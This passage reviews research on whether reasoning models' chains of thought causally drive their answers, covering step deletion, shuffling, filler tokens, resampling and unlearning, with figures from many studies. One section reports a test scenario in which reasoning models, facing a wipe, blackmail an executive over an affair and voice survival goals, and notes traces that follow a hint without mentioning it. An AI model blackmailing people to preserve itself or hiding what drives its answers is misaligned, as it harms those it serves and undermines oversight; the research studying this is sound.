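When the steps stopped short of an answer, Qwen could finish the calculation in about 40% of cases. When a wrong answer followed the same steps, its accuracy fell to 7.6%, and it repeated the wrong number 92% of the time. So it copied the wrong answer even in cases where it could have calculated the right one. Gemma scored only 60.4% with its steps intact, apparently because of the prompt format, so its results are harder to interpret.

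The wording around the last number also affected how often Qwen copied it. Qwen copied a wrong number 45% of the time when it appeared bare, and 77% of the time when it was presented as what the answer "should be". For models like Qwen, a deletion test that leaves the final answer in place mostly measures copying.

Larger models seem more selective about which answers they copy. In Liu's tests, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a false number at most 30% of the time. Chen, Liao and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS's AIME traces up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. When they also shuffled the lines, the same number of insertions lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.3%, perhaps because a false answer sometimes came last.

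This shows that GPT-OSS doesn't simply choose the most frequent answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues go further and suggest that the numerical relations in the trace suppress false answers. But their false answer was 123 for every question, and a number unrelated to the working is easy to dismiss. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) ran a very small test with more plausible errors. They changed digits in calculated results, and reasoning models often adopted the altered result even though the steps were correct.

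### Putting the lines in a different order

Shuffling keeps all the lines of a trace but scrambles their order. The table shows how this changed accuracy under forced answering, in percentage points.

| Questions | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo | −9.6 | −6.9 | −2.5 |

The loss was below 0.5 points in only five of the nine results, although Chen, Liao and colleagues state that it was below 0.5 points for all models in all three domains. The losses of 2.5 points could be chance, but OLMo's 9.6-point loss on code is much harder to attribute to chance. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning lost even more on code, 15.3 points, although it too was unaffected on AIME. Programming traces often contain draft code, and swapping two lines of a program can change what it does.

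In mathematics, a model can read the answer from a line such as "Thus answer 70" wherever it appears in the trace. That can't fully explain why shuffling the lines does little harm, because shuffling lowered GPT-OSS's score by only 2 points even when the answer was masked. Lines in a finished trace also tend to include their own context, as in "Thus b+7 can be 28 or 56." When both the letters and the answer were removed, shuffling lowered the score by 12 points, so the order seems to help when there are fewer words to show how the lines fit together.

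Shuffling all the words in an AIME trace left accuracy between 62% and 90%. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and can break up numbers, reduced it to between 1% and 16%.

All of this concerns how a model reads a finished trace. The line about the divisors of 56 makes sense in any position, but the model could write it only after deriving 56. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that models might eventually write reasoning steps in parallel, but they acknowledge that they tested only answer extraction. Order matters in training, since *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply when the training traces had shuffled steps.

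Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, nevertheless use sensitivity to order as a measure of whether an answer depends on its trace. They argue that deletion and inserted errors change the information available to the model, while shuffling leaves every line intact. Their score is

score = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. A high score means that shuffling makes the answer less likely.

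A model can get a low score and still depend on the trace. OLMo's AIME accuracy was the same after shuffling, but it fell from 78% to zero without the trace. A high score is also ambiguous for a small model, because Liu's models copied a number from the end of the trace, and shuffling usually moves the final answer elsewhere. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, finding that choosing among several answers by the model's confidence worked about as well after researchers shuffled the steps.

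The score seems useful as a reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with it, and the model scored 46.8% on unfamiliar logic problems and games, compared with 41.8% when it was trained only on whether its answers were correct. This gain is a good reason to use the score in training, but it doesn't show what the score measures.

### Extra computation from meaningless text

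A trace might also help simply because its length gives the model more positions to compute at. Researchers test this filler-token hypothesis by replacing reasoning with dots, counting sequences or repeated phrases.

Early results with filler tokens were mostly negative. A 2023 experiment found no benefit from replacing a commercial model's reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could use filler on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only after special training.

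Some recent models benefit from filler text without special training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with filler on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. But filler never matched real reasoning, and on the first set the benefit shrank beyond 2,048 tokens. Giving the model a short list of facts from the original trace recovered most of the gain from reasoning, even with reasoning turned off.

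Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what models compute while reading filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On another task, adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek gained only 3 points. The researchers could read intermediate values from the models' activations at the filler positions, which contained only dots.

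To check that the models used those values, the researchers copied the stored results at the dots from one question into a run on another with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values. The model's answer changed 34.7% of the time, and 6.4% of the time it became the first question's answer. Most changes were therefore other errors, but the first question's answer also became much more likely overall.

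Filler dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so the model can't use them to pass a result back to its lowest layer, as it can with written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues' readings are consistent with this. With filler, the intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as in a single run, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

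In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found that the benefit of filler varied with the model, the task and the type of filler. The benefit was small compared with that of written reasoning, and it sometimes persisted when the filler positions had no access to the question.

Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiments include a rough test of the same idea on harder problems. Replacing every token in the AIME traces with a random one left forced-answer accuracy at 0% for OLMo and DeepSeek and 12.5% for GPT-OSS. Random text may be an unusually poor filler, since Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped less than dots. But masking only the digits, which left all the words in place, reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy to 0%. On these problems, extra positions can't replace the numbers the model wrote down.

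## What the model writes again after a step is removed

Most of the experiments so far ended by forcing the model to answer. If the model can keep reasoning after a cut, it can restore what the researcher removed, as it probably would with the 56 in the bases trace. The removed line then looks unnecessary if accuracy is the only measure, even though the model needed its content and wrote it again. Experiments that let the model continue freely therefore have to check what it wrote after the cut as well as its final answer.

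### Where the outcome is still open

Bogdan and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model derived from R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. They considered the model settled once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and analysed only the sentences before that point.

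They measured each sentence's importance in two ways:

forced-answer importance = KL divergence between the forced answers just before and just after the sentence

counterfactual importance = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

In the second formula, S is the original sentence and T is the sentence the model writes in its place. A stands for the answers when S is kept, and A′ for the answers when the model continues from just before S. The condition T ≉ S is the filter on meaning from the opening section, which keeps only cases where a small language model scores the similarity of the two sentences below 0.8.

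GPT-4o labelled every sentence by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% plans, and 14% expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking. Under forced answering, calculations changed the answers most. Under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model derived from R1 showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

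One trace shows how both results can be true. The problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model starts with a shortcut, multiplying five hexadecimal digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13, the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of eventually answering correctly, which had been falling since sentence 6, jumped at sentence 13, though the model didn't finish the conversion until sentence 33.

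The table gives invented figures for a simplified version in which the model chooses the conversion half the time and always carries it out correctly. The rest of the time, it keeps the answer 20.

| Point in the trace | Correct if forced to answer | Correct if free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0% | 50% |
| After the plan, before the calculation | 0% | 100% |
| After the calculation | 100% | 100% |

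Forced answering assigns all the importance to the calculation, because the text before it doesn't contain enough for the model to answer immediately. Resampling assigns it all to the plan, because once the plan is written, the model will do the calculation on any run. The plan determines which calculation the model does, but the model still has to do it to reach the answer, so a calculation can be indispensable even when it has no counterfactual importance.

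The choice of problems also favours plans. The model was unreliable on all ten, so the outcome was never certain in advance. On a problem that the model solves every time, whatever route it takes, a plan should also score close to zero.

Calculations are also harder to score reliably, because the model tends to rewrite them in much the same form, which leaves few continuations with a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores are noisy when there are fewer than about ten such continuations. However, small samples tend to inflate KL divergence, which would raise the scores of calculations, so noise is unlikely to be the reason that plans scored higher.

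The same continuations can show whether a later sentence depends on an earlier one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often the later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when the earlier one is kept and when the model replaces it. In one of their examples, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights and wrote that the difference was 89. That sentence raised the chance of each of six later doubts and checks by 16 to 28 percentage points. In the next sentence, the model remarked that the difference seemed large, which raised the chance of five of the six by 25 to 32 points.

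The trace still ended with a wrong answer because the model had missed a four in the units place. The correct count is 188. The checks depended on the result they were checking, but they didn't correct the error.

### Keeping the content out

Bogdan and colleagues' filter checks only the sentence that replaces the original, so the removed content can still reappear later in the trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also check the rest of the trace. They resample from the target sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace at that sentence and resample again. They define the content's resilience as the number of rounds it survives.

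In the bases problem, the model might derive the 56 again in three continuations and try bases one at a time in the fourth. The resilience of that step would then be 3. To measure the effect of losing the content altogether, Macar and colleagues use only continuations in which it never returns:

D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here i is the position of the original sentence and T_j is the new sentence at position j.

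The researchers applied this method to a scenario in which an AI assistant at an invented company reads the staff's email and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, the lowest resilience of any category. Removing them for good hardly changed what the models did, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while plans had a larger effect. With the older measure, all the categories had looked about equally important.

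The result for plans is partly due to how Macar and colleagues select continuations. They select according to what the model wrote after the cut, which also selects for different outcomes, because a continuation in which the model never plans to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the reason the plan is missing.

The self-preservation result is harder to explain this way, because a model can write a threat without first declaring that it wants to survive. The result suggests that these declarations didn't drive the blackmail, but the motive itself still could have, since the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt and the model can act on them without saying so. Macar and colleagues therefore call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence.

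Removing one sentence at a time may not reveal some influences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter R1-derived model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasingly long openings of each trace into a prompt with no hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations of each opening. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the copied part grew, so removing any single sentence from such a trace might have little effect even though the sentences together had changed the answer.

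### Text the model would not have written

A researcher can also replace a step with new text, but the model may ignore text that doesn't fit. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared both kinds in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative or otherwise gave the model a reason to reconsider. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by other models or by the same model in a different context. The on-policy sentences came from resampling at the point of insertion.

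The effects of the off-policy sentences clustered around zero. Some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers mostly inserted text at the five most influential positions in each trace, but random positions gave similar results.

A model given identical text computes the same probabilities whoever wrote it, so the label "off-policy" doesn't explain the difference by itself. The methods must have supplied different sentences. In the category for pausing to think, the handwritten example is "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." The resampled one appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess." The resampled sentence offers the model an alternative to blackmail, so its content may matter as much as its fit with the context.

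Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion, and repeated the test on maths problems from MATH.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
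| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan almost as often after foreign sentences as after resampled ones, yet only the resampled ones had much effect on the outcome. After a foreign sentence, the model may have returned to its original plan later in the trace, or switched from one threatening plan to another.

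In maths, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Yet resampled sentences scored higher on a separate 0-to-5 scale for the size of the local effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. So the finding that foreign text has little effect is well supported for these two decision scenarios but not for maths, where researchers do most of their pruning experiments.

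Many of the edits in earlier sections also introduced foreign text, including the numbers that Zhao and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues changed at random. Those experiments forced the model to answer, which left it little room to repair the edit, but a model can still ignore a number that makes no sense.

### How models recover, and what it costs

Reasoning models seem to recover routinely from changes to their reasoning traces, at least on problems they can already solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They kept the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each model's own trace and altered it in one of seven ways. The model then wrote eight continuations,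 and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five gave the correct answer. They collected about 2.9 million continuations in total.

Most of the models recovered from nearly all the interruptions, though early ones did more harm than late ones. In a harder test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five for QwQ-32B, from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-derived model, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

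Robustness to these changes depends largely on the ability of the model that continues the trace. The researchers tested this by altering a trace 30% of the way through and having a different model continue it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued traces by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to its 99.3% with its own traces. When the small model continued QwQ's traces, it was robust on 67.1%, less than 2 points above the 65.3% it managed with its own.

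The length of the continuation shows some effects that accuracy does not. The table shows how much the length of the traces changed from the originals, excluding the inserted text. The medians are taken across the nine models.

| Alteration | Median of nine models | R1-derived Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% | +14% | +8% | +404% |
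| Add a wrong step | +16% | +32% | +16% | +390% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% | +66% | +18% | +392% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +18% | +111% | +6% | +502% |
| Replace the last step with the start of an unrelated trace | +35% | +146% | +35% | +441% |
| Replace the last step with text from Wikipedia | +158% | +665% | +167% | +625% |
| Paraphrase everything so far | −37% | −37% | −44% | +331% |

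Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces about five times as long even after a correct step, so most of its extra text can't come from repairing an error. A correct step lengthened traces by 50% on average across all nine models, but by only 6% when Phi is excluded.

Two of the alterations replace the last step with something irrelevant. Both remove the same content, yet the model wrote far more additional text after a Wikipedia passage than after an unrelated trace. Most of the extra length after the Wikipedia passage must therefore come from the distraction and not from the missing step. Isolating the effect of the missing step would have required deleting it, inserting nothing and measuring the extra length. That control would suit pruning experiments in general, because a model has to use additional tokens to restore lost content.

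Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to expressions of doubt. A language model classified each of the 20 sentences after an interruption by whether it expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In an undisturbed trace, about 15% of sentences do. The rate rose sharply after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the interruption was Wikipedia text about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it.

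Adding "Wait" after the altered text increased robustness further, usually by a small amount. On the logic problems, the gain was 20.5 points when an unrelated trace interrupted the model at the 10% mark, and between 0.6 and 3.2 points for the other alterations at that point.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it was meant to be harmless. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased passages questioned earlier reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident style, at 7.6%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that losing the doubtful wording made the models less likely to correct themselves. Some of the loss may simply come from paraphrases that changed or omitted content. GPT-5.1 checked 100 paraphrases each from maths and logic, and judged 7% and 8%, respectively, not to be equivalent to the original. The paraphrasing model also had instructions to stop before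 any final answer, so a late paraphrase could remove an answer the reasoning model had already reached.

### Training the model not to write a step

Deleting a step can leave copies of its content in later steps, and resampling lets the model write that content again. A third approach avoids both problems by changing the model's weights instead of the text.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of reasoning steps for multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They train a copy of the model to forget the information in one step, then ask it the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful to what the model had stored in its weights. They tested four models on four sets of questions and found that forgetting a key step often changed the answer. People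 did not reliably find the steps that mattered in this test plausible.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. That excludes the problems on which the trace makes the difference. A mathematical step may also mean little without the steps before it, which is why Li, Bai and colleagues adapted the method for their interventional step credit. Their procedure for a single step is as follows:

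1. Keep the question and all the text before the step, and discard the step and everything after it.
2. Force the original model to answer from that prefix, and record the answer.
3. Train a copy of the model with five small updates that make it less likely to write the step after that prefix.
4. Give both models the same prefix, without the step, and measure how confident each one is in the recorded answer.

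Write h for the prefix, s for the step and a for the recorded answer. The training in item 3 minimises two terms. One of them, known as negative preference optimisation, is

−(2/β) log σ( β log [ p_old(s | h) ÷ p_new(s | h) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that Li, Bai and colleagues set to 0.1. This term falls as the new model becomes less likely to write the step, and its pressure weakens once the step is already unlikely. The other term penalises the copy for changing its predictions on unrelated traces. The credit is then

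credit = | ℓ_old(a | h) − ℓ_new(a | h) |

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer.

The rationale is that a model has already begun to predict its next step by the end of the prefix. Suppressing that step should destabilize the current answer if the answer relies on it, but should make little difference if the prefix alone supports the answer.

This assumption limits what the credit can measure, because the procedure records the model's answer before the step appears in the trace. In the bases problem, suppose the prefix contains only the setup and the step being scored derives the 56. A model that can't do the rest of the calculation silently might record a guess such as 21. The credit then measures how far the training shifted confidence in 21, not how much a written 56 would have helped the model find 28, 56, and finally 70. When the model needs the trace as working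 memory, a step may help only once the model can read it, and this procedure never lets the model read it.

A step may also get high credit just for containing the answer, even if it adds nothing to the reasoning. Training a model not to write "Thus answer 70" after a certain prefix will probably make it less likely to write 70 in any sentence after that prefix. Li, Bai and colleagues exclude the final-answer step from the scoring, but a trace may state its answer several times before that. They could check for this effect by suppressing a sentence that contains the same number but adds nothing.

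The same concern applies to the pruning test in the section on deletion, where step credit generally did best on 50 correct traces. Li, Bai and colleagues hid the final-answer step in that test, but they don't describe hiding earlier statements of the answer. If those statements get high credit, pruning by credit would keep them, and the model could copy the answer from them.

In a second test, the researchers chose one high-credit and one low-credit step from each of 100 traces. The altered model wrote four completions from the prefix, which they compared with four reference completions by the original model. The original model's completions don't always agree with each other, so the researchers also compared the references with four more completions from that model. The excess flip rate is the altered model's rate of disagreement with the references minus the original model's. If those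 rates were 35% and 10%, the excess would be 25 percentage points.

The excess was much larger for high-credit steps, both in the 7-billion-parameter model and in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Greater overall damage from the training doesn't explain this difference, because models that had lost a high-credit step did about as well as models that had lost a low-credit one on 25 unrelated problems that the original model had answered correctly in all four attempts.

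These controls are sensible, but the flip test is nearly circular. A step gets high credit because suppressing it changes the model's confidence in its answer, and the test then shows that suppressing it changes the answer. An independent test would be to choose steps by their credit, block attention to them in the finished trace, and see whether the later tokens become less likely.

Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the credit assigned to a step is only as accurate as the unlearning, which may suppress more or less than the intended step. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) follows Tutek and colleagues in suppressing only content words, and skips steps with too few. Li, Bai and colleagues suppress the whole step, so some of the effect may come from its phrasing.

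Each score also requires a separate short training run. So for each model, Li, Bai and colleagues scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces once, labelled the top 40% as important, and trained another model to predict those labels during reinforcement learning.

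## Training on shortened traces

If a model fine-tuned on pruned traces stays accurate on new questions, it has learned to answer without the kind of text the researchers removed. The original model may still have used that text.

Suppose researchers took thousands of traces like the one for the bases problem and deleted the line that finds the remainder, 56. The shortened traces would go straight from b + 7 and 9b + 7 to the divisors of 56. A model trained on them might learn to compute the 56 within its layers. But the model that wrote the original traces still worked out the 56 in writing and then factorised it.

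A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. The model may need the missing steps, or it may have learned to write disjointed text from training examples with gaps in them.

### Removing checks or removing derivations

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, made the most direct comparison between kinds of segment. They started from a public collection of about 17,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and shortened them with a method they call Prune-on-Logic:

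1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels each piece of the trace as a node, which does some reasoning, or a connection, such as "Now I need to check".
2. For each node, Gemini picks the smallest set of earlier pieces that justifies it, then rechecks its choices. This gives a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that build on it.
3. A small model scores the nodes that have exactly one arrow in and one arrow out.
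4. The researchers delete the lowest-scoring nodes and fine-tune on what remains.

The score is

score = perplexity without the node − perplexity with the node

where both perplexities cover the text up to the end of the next node. If removing a node raises the perplexity from 4.0 to 4.6, the node scores 0.6. Xiao and colleagues' PIR score, from the section on deletion, measures the perplexity of the final answer. This one measures only how well the neighbouring text hangs together, so a step that leads smoothly into a dead end can score highly.

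The researchers applied the method separately to all nodes, reasoning nodes only, and verification nodes only. They then fine-tuned two R1-derived models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The table shows average accuracy over five test sets when they removed every node of a given kind.

| Removed from the training traces | Llama: accuracy | Llama: output length | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: output length |
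|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 4,556 tokens | 57.0% | 4,344 tokens |
| All verification nodes | 62.9% | −5.7% | 63.0% | −9.5% |
| All reasoning nodes | 38.1% | −63.1% | 41.5% | −82.1% |
| All nodes | 10.4% | −89.6% | 18.1% | −89.4% |

The perplexity score doesn't affect these results, because ranking nodes makes no difference when pruning removes every node of a given type. The results instead test Gemini's division of the trace into reasoning and verification. The models appear to have needed the derivations and to have done better without the checks.

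Damaged text partly explains the collapse in the last two rows. In *STOP*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same two models on responses with the whole trace removed. On MATH-500, Qwen still scored 77.2% and Llama 60.8%. After training on traces with only the reasoning nodes removed, the scores were 48.8% and 51.4%, and with all nodes removed they were below 15%. The two teams used different training questions, so the comparison is rough. But a model shouldn't do so much worse after training on part of a trace than after training on none unless the remaining text does harm.

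In one example from Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' appendix, the problem is to find how many battalions an army can form from 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers if each battalion needs 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers. The model trained on traces without nodes correctly calculated that there are 5 ways to choose the first group and 45 to choose the second, but it stopped before multiplying them to get 225. It could do the calculations but had apparently learned to stop too soon.

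### Testing the gain from cutting checks

Removing only some of the verification nodes lowered Llama's average accuracy from 57.7% with uncut traces to 56.5%, 57.1% and 53.6% at the three partial settings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Qwen gained between 0.3 and 2.0 points.

The meaning of the settings is also unclear. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues define the number as the share of nodes removed, but they also label the uncut baseline 1.0. If 0.9 means removing most of the checks, Llama loses 4.1 points at that setting, then gains 9.3 when the last few are removed. If 0.9 means keeping most of them, removing a few lowers its score by 4.1 points, while removing all of them raises it by 5.2. We would expect neither pattern if checks steadily hurt performance.

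Chance could explain much of this. The average gives equal weight to five test sets, and most of them are small. AMC 2023 has 40 questions, and the two years of AIME have 60. Together, these American competition sets account for 4.0 points of Llama's 5.2-point gain and 4.5 of Qwen's 6.0, or 9 and 11 more correct answers. Most of the scores on GSM8K are consistent with a total of 97 questions, and those on a set of general reasoning tasks with 108, so both appear to be small samples of much larger sets. Llama's AMC score also fell from 60.0% to 37.5% between two neighbouring settings that removed only some of the checks, a larger change than the 15 points it gained when every check was removed.

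Training on shortened traces probably gives some real improvement over training on R1's uncut traces, since accuracy rose on all five test sets for both models. On MATH-500, the only large set, the models answered 15 and 16 more questions correctly. But training on the uncut traces may itself have lowered accuracy. The models trained on them scored 81.2% (Llama) and 82.8% (Qwen) on MATH-500, while the same models with no extra training scored 87.9% and 87.8% in Xu and colleagues' tests.

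Xu and colleagues found that this kind of harm can be large. Fine-tuning Qwen on fewer than 1,000 of R1's traces lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 87.8% to 27.8%, while fine-tuning it on its own traces left it at 87.6%. With shortened versions of R1's traces, accuracy was 54.0%. When traces suit a model badly, shortening them may help regardless of which parts are removed. To rule this out, Prune-on-Logic would need a control that removes the same amount of text without regard to its function.

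The label "verification" is also imprecise, because it can cover steps that change the answer. In one of the examples, the problem is to find the ratio of length to perimeter for a room 19 feet long and 11 feet wide. Pruning shortens the trace from 503 tokens to 181, and the deleted text includes a passage that checks whether 19:60 can be simplified. It can't, so deleting the check doesn't affect the answer. If the room were 20 feet by 10, the same check would reduce 20:60 to 1:3, and a trace without it would stop before the ratio was in its simplest form.

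A further experiment removed the connections from the verification passages and kept the nodes. Average accuracy fell to 31.8% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues describe connections as having a negligible effect on the model's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than 25 points. The scores on individual benchmarks suggest a technical fault. Both models scored 2.5% on AMC but 28.3% on AIME, the harder competition, so the scoring may have missed correct answers on some sets.

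### Do the trained models still check?

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues don't report how often their trained models verify an answer, but the output lengths suggest that the models didn't stop checking. Removing the checks shortened the example about the room by 64%, while the trained models' outputs shrank by less than 10%. In Kang and colleagues' eight models, the text after the first candidate answer made up between 17% and 48% of all tokens, so a model that had stopped checking should have shortened its outputs by more than the trained models did.

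Xu and colleagues had each model write four traces per question, kept a correct one of medium length, and cut it after the first segment that states the correct answer. They then trained the model on about 900 of these shortened traces. After training, Qwen still wrote an average of 5.8 segments after its first final answer on medium-difficulty MATH-500 problems, down from 12.1 before training.

Verification made up 24.0% of the segments in the trained model's traces, down from 30.9%. Backtracking fell from 7.9% to 4.3%, and exploration of new approaches rose from 23.1% to 32.6%. Because the model still checks its work, we can't infer from its accuracy how it would do without checking.

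The rule for cutting helps to explain why. It removes only the text after the first *correct* conclusion, so if the model first reached a wrong answer and a check exposed the error, that check stays in the training text. The model therefore still trains on examples in which checking helped.

The table shows Xu and colleagues' results averaged over the two models. The second column covers GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and the third leaves out AIME, which has only 30 questions.

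| Training text | Accuracy, all three sets | Accuracy without AIME | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 87.5% | – |
| The model's own full traces | 76.1% | 85.8% | 9.9% |
| The same traces, cut at the first correct conclusion | 72.6% | 87.2% | 32.5% |
| The same traces, cut at a random segment | 61.9% | 81.2% | 42.1% |

Training on traces cut at the first correct conclusion doesn't seem to reduce accuracy compared with no training. Compared with training on full traces, it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and this comparison is fairer because only the cut differs. The whole loss comes from AIME, where the models trained on full traces gave 34 correct answers out of 60 and those trained on shortened traces gave 26. Later checks may matter more on hard questions, where the first answer is more often wrong, but a difference of eight answers is too small to confirm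 this. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, reporting Llama's MATH-500 accuracy with shortened traces as 87.7% in the table and 84.4% in one passage of the text.

Random cuts did much worse, so it matters where a training trace ends. Many of the random cuts must have fallen before the model found the answer, leaving those examples with incomplete derivations.

### Why scrambled traces make poor training text

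The clearest evidence on damaged training text comes from *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, whose subtitle declares that structure matters and content does not. The researchers took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and trained it on 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. Its average accuracy on four sets of maths problems rose from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper's table gives the first figure as 56.7%, but the four scores in that row average 54.2%.)

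The researchers then repeated the training on altered traces. Another language model divided each trace into steps wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or another break in the reasoning. The researchers deleted some steps, replaced them with steps from other problems, or shuffled them. They did not change the worked solution that follows each trace.

| Alteration | A third of the steps | Two thirds | All steps |
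|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |

Shuffling every step removed 10 of the 12 points that the model gained from intact traces. Short outputs can't explain this loss, because the model trained on fully shuffled traces wrote an average of 18,054 tokens on AIME, compared with 13,088 for the model trained on intact ones. Shorter outputs may explain the effect of deletion, since deleting two thirds of the steps roughly halved the length of the AIME outputs.

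Changes to the content lowered accuracy less. Accuracy was 63.1% after training on traces that ended in wrong answers, 63.0% after removing all sentences with words such as "wait" and "but", and 62.0% after replacing 70% of the digits with random ones. It fell to 2.7% when all the digits were replaced, so content does matter when too little of it is left to learn from. The contrast in the subtitle is also weaker when the changes are small. Altering a third of the steps lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as training on wrong answers or removing the keywords.

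Shuffling the lines of a finished trace barely affects whether a model can read a mathematical answer from it, as an earlier section reported. The reason it spoils training lies in what the model has available in each case. When a model reads a trace, all the lines are already there, and attention can reach any of them. When it learns from a trace, it practises predicting each token from the tokens before it:

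loss = −Σ log p(token | question, all earlier tokens)

In the bases problem, shuffling might put "only 28 and 56 are larger than 16" before the line that derives the 56. A reader can still combine the two lines, but a model training on the shuffled trace has to predict the 28 and the 56 from text that doesn't yet contain the remainder. It can either work out the numbers without writing the steps or learn to state numbers without support. When it later writes its own trace, it won't have a finished derivation further down to draw on.

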